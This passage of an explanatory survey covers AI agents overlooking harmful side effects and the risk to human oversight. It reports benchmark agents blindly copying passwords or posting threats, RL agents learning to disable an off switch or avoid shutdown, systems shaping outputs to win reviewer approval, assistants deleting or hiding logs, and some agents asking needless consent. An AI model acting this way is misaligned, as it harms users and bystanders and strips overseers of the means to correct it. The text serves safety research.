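Other cases look more like omission. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a user wants a backup of a project folder that contains a link to a private password file stored elsewhere. The agent's program follows the link and copies the passwords into the backup. The request has nothing to do with the password file, which comes along with the project much as the bomb came along with R1's wagon. The hidden test detects the copied passwords but doesn't show whether the agent had noticed the link.

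In one BLIND-ACT task, a user asks the agent to copy the contents of a text file and post them as a comment. The file contains a death threat. GPT-4.1 opened the file, quoted the threat in its notes, then worked out where to click and which keys would copy the text. Shayegani and colleagues call this execution-first bias, meaning that the agent thinks about how to take the next step and not about whether to take it. The agent had all the information it needed to foresee the result, so if it overlooked that result, the failure was in its search for consequences and not in its knowledge. However, written reasoning may leave out things the model has taken into account, so the notes don't prove that the agent failed to consider the result.

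Shayegani and colleagues ran a general version of the reminder test for omission described earlier. One prompt told agents not to pursue the goal blindly and to consider matters such as safety, privacy and feasibility. The other also told them to pause and reflect before every step. The table shows how often the judge found that agents still intended to pursue the goal blindly.

| Model | Usual instructions | Consider the context | Also reflect before each step |
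|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 52.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 83.3% | 88.8% |
| Average of all nine | 80.8% | 65.2% | 61.4% |

The reminder removed about two thirds of the problem for Claude Opus 4 and almost none of it for Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts didn't name the particular harm in each task, so an agent that improved had to identify it. This fits the explanation that the agents had left the harm out of their reasoning, at least for the models that improved most. As with any reminder, though, they may only have been responding to a hint that the user wanted caution.

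A failure to improve is harder to interpret. An agent that goes ahead after a general reminder may be indifferent to the harm, or it may have looked for problems and missed this one. Weaker models are more likely to have missed it. A reminder that named the harm would help tell the two cases apart.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, made agents work out consequences more systematically. Before acting, the agent draws a causal influence diagram. The diagram has nodes for the agent's possible decisions, facts and outcomes it doesn't control, and the objectives at stake, with arrows from causes to effects. A program rejects diagrams with loops or disconnected parts. At each step, the agent locates its current situation in the diagram and reasons about where its next action would lead. It can then add anything new it has learned to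 the diagram.

With the method, GPT-4o refused 80% of the risky tasks on a benchmark of phone tasks, 54 percentage points more than with a prompt that asked it to write down safety considerations first. In one task, the user asked the agent to share the most recent message, which contained a verification code. With the simpler prompt, the agent explained that it shouldn't share sensitive information, and then shared the message. With the method's diagram, which included a possible privacy violation, it asked the user for consent. The agent could already foresee this harm without the diagram, so better foresight can't be the only reason the method works.

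The researchers' comparison of two versions of the method is more informative about what the agent leaves out. The agent kept its original diagram throughout in one version and updated it as it went in the other.

| Version | Risky phone tasks refused | Ordinary phone tasks completed | Price per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original diagram only | 37.1% (13 of 35) | 48.6% (17 of 35) | $0.010 |
| Updated diagram | 80.0% (28 of 35) | 60.0% (21 of 35) | $0.027 |

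Many of the risks in these tasks appear only after the agent starts. For example, a user might ask the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the messages turn out to discuss a theft. A diagram drawn from the request alone would leave out the theft. When the agent could add what it found to the diagram, it refused far more of the risky tasks. It also completed more of the ordinary ones, so it hadn't simply become more inclined to refuse.

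Both versions asked the agent to consider safety, so this instruction alone doesn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the agent with the fixed diagram often left out a consequence that it would have taken into account if the diagram had included it. But updating the diagram also prompts the agent to think again at every step, so some of the gain may come from repetition. The sample is small, the models date from 2024, and some of the risky requests are openly malicious, so refusing them doesn't always require foresight.

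Updating was worthwhile only where the agent had something new to learn. On a coding benchmark in which the request itself contained the dangerous code, updating doubled the price of each action but raised the refusal rate only from 46.4% to 46.9%. This is expected from the value of considering, because most relevant consequences were already in the original diagram. On average, each action cost about three times as much with the full method as with ordinary prompting. The full method also made some agents overcautious, so that they asked for consent before reading text messages even when the user's request depended on reading them.

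### Tests that would separate the explanations

BLIND-ACT, SABENCH and VeriHarm-Bench don't include two of the earlier tests for omission: varying how much reasoning an agent can do before it acts, and asking the same model directly about the harm.

Varying how much one model reasons tests the effect of reasoning much better than comparing different models does. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason at length, had the highest rate of blind goal pursuit in BLIND-ACT. But it was the only model that received a text description of the screen instead of an image, so it couldn't have noticed a harmful picture.

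The benchmarks also can't show whether agents overlook harm to third parties more than harm to their users. The damage in VeriHarm-Bench is mostly to files and settings on the user's own system. ClashBench covers harm to another task, which may belong to the same user or someone else, but it has no matching cases where the agent would do equal damage to its own user's work.

Researchers could adapt VeriHarm-Bench to test for omission. After an agent has emptied the source file, they could show the same model two finished programs in a new session, one that empties the file and one that keeps it and records which lines have been copied. They would ask the model to choose one, without hinting at which is safer. If it nearly always chose the program that keeps the file, it would appear to value the file when it considers the loss, so omission would be a plausible explanation for the original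 run. If it often chose the other program, indifference would be more likely, unless the model believed that the user had agreed to lose the file. Researchers could check for that belief by showing the model the original request in another session and asking whether the request allows the agent to empty the file.

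## Effects on oversight

The benchmarks for AI agents mostly test for damage to files, settings and other people's tasks. An agent can also damage people's ability to find and correct its mistakes. This damage is harder for the agent to model, because its size depends on mistakes the agent hasn't noticed and on what people would have done about them.

### Why these effects take so much effort to model

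In the shared-drive example, losing the activity log was worth −3. Suppose that figure comes from a 0.1 chance that the assistant has made a serious mistake, a 0.6 chance that the log would lead the supervisor to it in time, and a saving of 50 if she corrects it:

0.1 × 0.6 × 50 = 3

The log is valuable only for mistakes the assistant doesn't know about, because it would already have fixed the others. To value the log, the assistant therefore has to estimate how often it is wrong without noticing. If it puts the chance of a serious mistake at 0.01 instead of 0.1, it values the log at 0.3. Leaving aside the colleague's file, it will then delete the folder, because deleting is worth 1 more in task value. An overconfident agent therefore undervalues oversight most in the cases where it most needs it.

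The 0.6 is hard to estimate too, because it depends on when the supervisor opens the log, what she concludes from it and what she does next. Predicting this requires a model of her beliefs. Suppose a planner describes its situation with 30 yes-or-no facts, and also records whether the supervisor believes each fact, disbelieves it or has no view. This multiplies the number of possible states by 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion. The planner also can't observe her beliefs directly.

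### Changing what other people know

In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the title phrase for side effects on what people or other agents know or believe. An AI system can create a false belief by saying something untrue, by doing something that others misinterpret, or by changing the world without telling anyone. It can also leave people ignorant, as when a robot moves objects to places nobody knows about. Even a true belief can do harm. In one of their examples, set during a pandemic, Bob stays at home because he wrongly thinks the mall is closed. His virtual assistant tells him it is open, so he goes there and gets infected.

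Klassen and colleagues tested a remedy in a small simulated kitchen. A robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a person comes in who didn't see what the robot did and can't see inside closed cupboards. The robot's reward includes the score it expects her to get, given what she has been able to observe. The researchers compared this robot with one whose reward left her out and one whose reward included her score but that assumed she could see everything. The table shows how much worse off she was in each case. Each action she takes lowers her score by 1.

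| Situation | Robot ignores her | Robot assumes she sees everything | Robot allows for what she can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| She wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She wants the dishes and checks only one cupboard | She can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| The floor is wet | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

On the wet floor, the quickest route knocks over a warning sign. The robot in the middle column gives full weight to the person's injury, but it doesn't predict that she will slip, because it expects her to see the water. This is a clear case of omission, since the robot's objective includes her and its model leaves out only the limits of what she knows. The robot in the last column takes two extra steps to walk around the sign.

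A penalty for making states unreachable would probably not have applied when the robot put the dishes in the wrong cupboard, because it didn't damage them and could easily have put them back.

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the person's possible strategies by hand and gave them to the robot, so the results show what a robot can do with a model of the person but not how it could get one. Their method also represents her beliefs only indirectly, so it penalises a false belief only if the belief leads to a worse result for her. For example, a supervisor who wrongly thinks that everything is in order may be no worse off for months.

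### Waiting for someone who might say no

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent would want people to be able to stop it. A robot wants whatever is best for a human and is considering an action, but it isn't sure how good the action would be for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

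Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4, and the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is worth +6 and stops it when it is worth −4, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.

In general, if U is the value of the action and the human always decides correctly, the gain from waiting over the better of the two alternatives is

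min( P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] )

By waiting, the robot keeps the possible benefit it would lose by switching off and avoids the possible harm it would risk by acting. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of those two options, is the smaller of the two amounts, here min(3, 2) = 2. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

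The result depends on how the robot models the human, even though its objective is the same throughout.

| How the robot models the human | Estimated value of waiting | Best choice on that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out her response | 1 | Act, if waiting takes any effort |
| She stops half of all actions at random | 0.5 | Act |
| She stops the harmful actions | 3 | Wait |

The robot in the middle row correctly predicts that she will stop it half the time, but its model leaves out the connection between her decision and the value of the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if a robot treats the human's decision as a random event, like lightning, waiting never looks better than the best alternative.

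The analysis so far assumes that the human is never wrong. In the paper's example of where this would be a bad assumption, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 3 − 5e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 0.4. If the robot is already confident, the human has to be much more reliable for waiting to be better.

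| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which acting looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.99 | 5.9 | 5.94 | 0.7% |

The result can therefore fail when the robot is overconfident. Suppose the human is wrong 5% of the time, and the robot believes the action is good with probability 0.99 when the correct probability is 0.5. The robot acts and gets 1 on average, when waiting would have got it 2.75.

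The researchers' own model of human error is gentler, because the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The term after the minus sign is what the robot would lose if the human made those corrections at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) says these assumptions about belief and error are typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human mistakes.

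Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that exaggerates its uncertainty is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the human is the only source of information in their game. If the robot could find out for itself whether the action was worth +6 or −4, it could get 3 on average without her, and would gain nothing by keeping her involved.

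Another limit concerns agents that are certain of their goals. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that such an agent generally does better if people are less likely to override it, provided that it expects no useful correction from them. Correction can still be useful to it because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot with exactly the right objective may lack a fact that the human has. For example, an assistant can know how much it values a colleague's only copy of a file without knowing whether the folder contains one, so it has a reason to ask her.

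The human can also lose her ability to judge the agent's actions. If she needs a log to tell a +6 action from a −4 one, the best she can do without it is allow everything, which is worth 1 on average. Waiting for her is then no better than acting, so an agent that accidentally destroys the log also removes its own reason to wait.

### Learning as if nobody will intervene

In the off-switch game, a better model of the human makes the robot more willing to accept oversight. Leaving the human out of the model can also help, because an agent that doesn't predict interruptions has no reason to prevent them.

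*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors. Nobody intended to teach it that, and a robot that can learn to avoid the rain might also learn to avoid being shut down.

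Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target, where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over all possible next actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), for the next action a′ that the robot really takes

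This example treats the shutdown as an action that the person forces on the robot, and ignores discounting and anything after the trip. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher value, so it values going outside at 1, however often it rains. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken, which averages 0.5. A robot trained with Q-learning therefore goes outside, while one trained with Sarsa stays in and sorts boxes, which is worth 0.6.

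Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns to act as though there will never be another. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that a simple change to Sarsa provides it. The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions can't be certain from the start, though their probability can rise towards 1. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover environments where the agent can cause permanent losses, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

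Research on safely interruptible agents assumes that the designers have already given the agent the right reward, so it has nothing to learn from being stopped. This makes it almost the opposite of the robot in the off-switch game, which treats being switched off as evidence about what the human wants. If a supervisor stops a safely interruptible assistant from deleting a shared folder, the assistant won't try to prevent her from stopping it again, but it will be just as ready to delete the next folder.

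*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any case where the action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose, for example because of a supervisor, a safety constraint or a broken motor. The paper adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to the usual Markov decision process, which gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's plan is π.

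The researchers compared four algorithms, including two versions of Sarsa and evolution strategies. "Virtual" Sarsa updates its estimates with a next action drawn from the agent's own plan, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the action actually carried out. Evolution strategies try variations of a whole plan and favour those that get the most reward. They also ran all four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random.

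| Algorithm | Changes it takes into account | Left the off switch alone | Avoided the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | None | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | None | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Those to later actions | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Those to current and later actions | No | Yes |

No algorithm did well at both avoiding the whisky, which damages the agent, and ignoring a supervisor's changes to its actions. If designers represent the two effects in the same way, an agent that can't foresee the supervisor's changes can't foresee the damage either. Designers can sometimes avoid this by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the supervisor's as a change to the action. Q-learning then accounts for the whisky's effect and ignores the supervisor's.

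In another test, a supervisor checked the agent's behaviour before letting it do the real task. The agents that ignored this supervision earned less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because their faults remained visible. They conclude that designers can deliberately choose algorithms that make an agent ignore parts of its situation.

These results concern simple algorithms, and the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover versions that store a separate estimate for every state and action. They don't establish that a language model, which is trained on a great deal of text about supervisors and off switches before anyone gives it a task, would ignore its overseers.

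### Leaving people out altogether

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue that researchers should put more work into advanced AI systems that have no model of people. Their main reason is that people could then check the results independently. They imagine a system that designs a city's transport network. People test the system on invented cities before using it on a real one. If the system models transport but not people, a design that looks good probably is good. But a system that also models what reviewers approve of may have produced a design that suits them and not the city.

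Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's designs are good and that good designs always pass review. If bad designs pass 10% of the time, a design that passes is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 0.91. If the system has learned what reviewers like and its bad designs pass 80% of the time, that probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.56. Approval is then much weaker evidence that a design is good, even though the reviewers are just as careful as before.

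Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that an ordinary bug could do more harm in a system that models people accurately than in one that knows nothing about them. They think the first kind of system is only a small change away from one that manipulates people.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede several points against building systems without models of people. It is hard to tell a system what people want without giving it information about people, and some designs, such as transport networks, are for people to use. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. Removing the model of people also doesn't make checks fully independent. If people reject bad designs and adjust the system until one passes, they select for designs that get past their checks, although Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker.

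Keeping a system ignorant of people can also weaken oversight. People may want to correct how a system reasons as well as what it produces, and a system trained on such corrections will learn about the people who make them. Giving up that feedback to keep the system ignorant could make it less safe. How much this matters probably depends on the system's task. A system that predicts protein shapes needs to know very little about people, but one that answers a manager's email needs to know quite a lot.

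### Which omissions protect oversight

Whether an agent can safely leave the overseer out of its model depends mainly on whether oversight needs the agent's help. A person can shut down the warehouse robot without its help as long as it doesn't resist, so leaving out future interruptions protects her control by removing its reason to resist. In the off-switch game, oversight requires the robot to stop and ask the human. A robot that leaves out her response has no reason to consult her, even though it also has no reason to evade her.

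Supervisors of office assistants usually rely on them to leave records intact and to ask before making doubtful changes, though current agents often fail to ask. The most damaging facts for an assistant to leave out are therefore that people see only part of what it does and that their decisions depend on what they see. An assistant that doesn't take these facts into account may delete a log or move a folder without intending to hide anything.

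Adding those facts to the model has a drawback, because a kitchen robot that knows where a person will look for the dishes also knows where she won't. An agent whose objective gives proper weight to other people will use that knowledge to keep them informed, but one with a faulty objective could use it to mislead them. The case for leaving people out of the model is therefore strongest when designers don't trust the objective and can do without the agent's cooperation.

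Designers can protect oversight without requiring the agent to predict its value. If they store the agent's logs where it can't change them, it doesn't need to know who reads them. They can also give it a fixed rule, such as never deleting records of its own actions, which takes far less computation than modeling its supervisor's beliefs. But a rule covers only the cases its designers anticipated. An agent that never deletes a log could still archive the folder containing it, and a supervisor who looks in the old location might find nothing and assume there was nothing to review.
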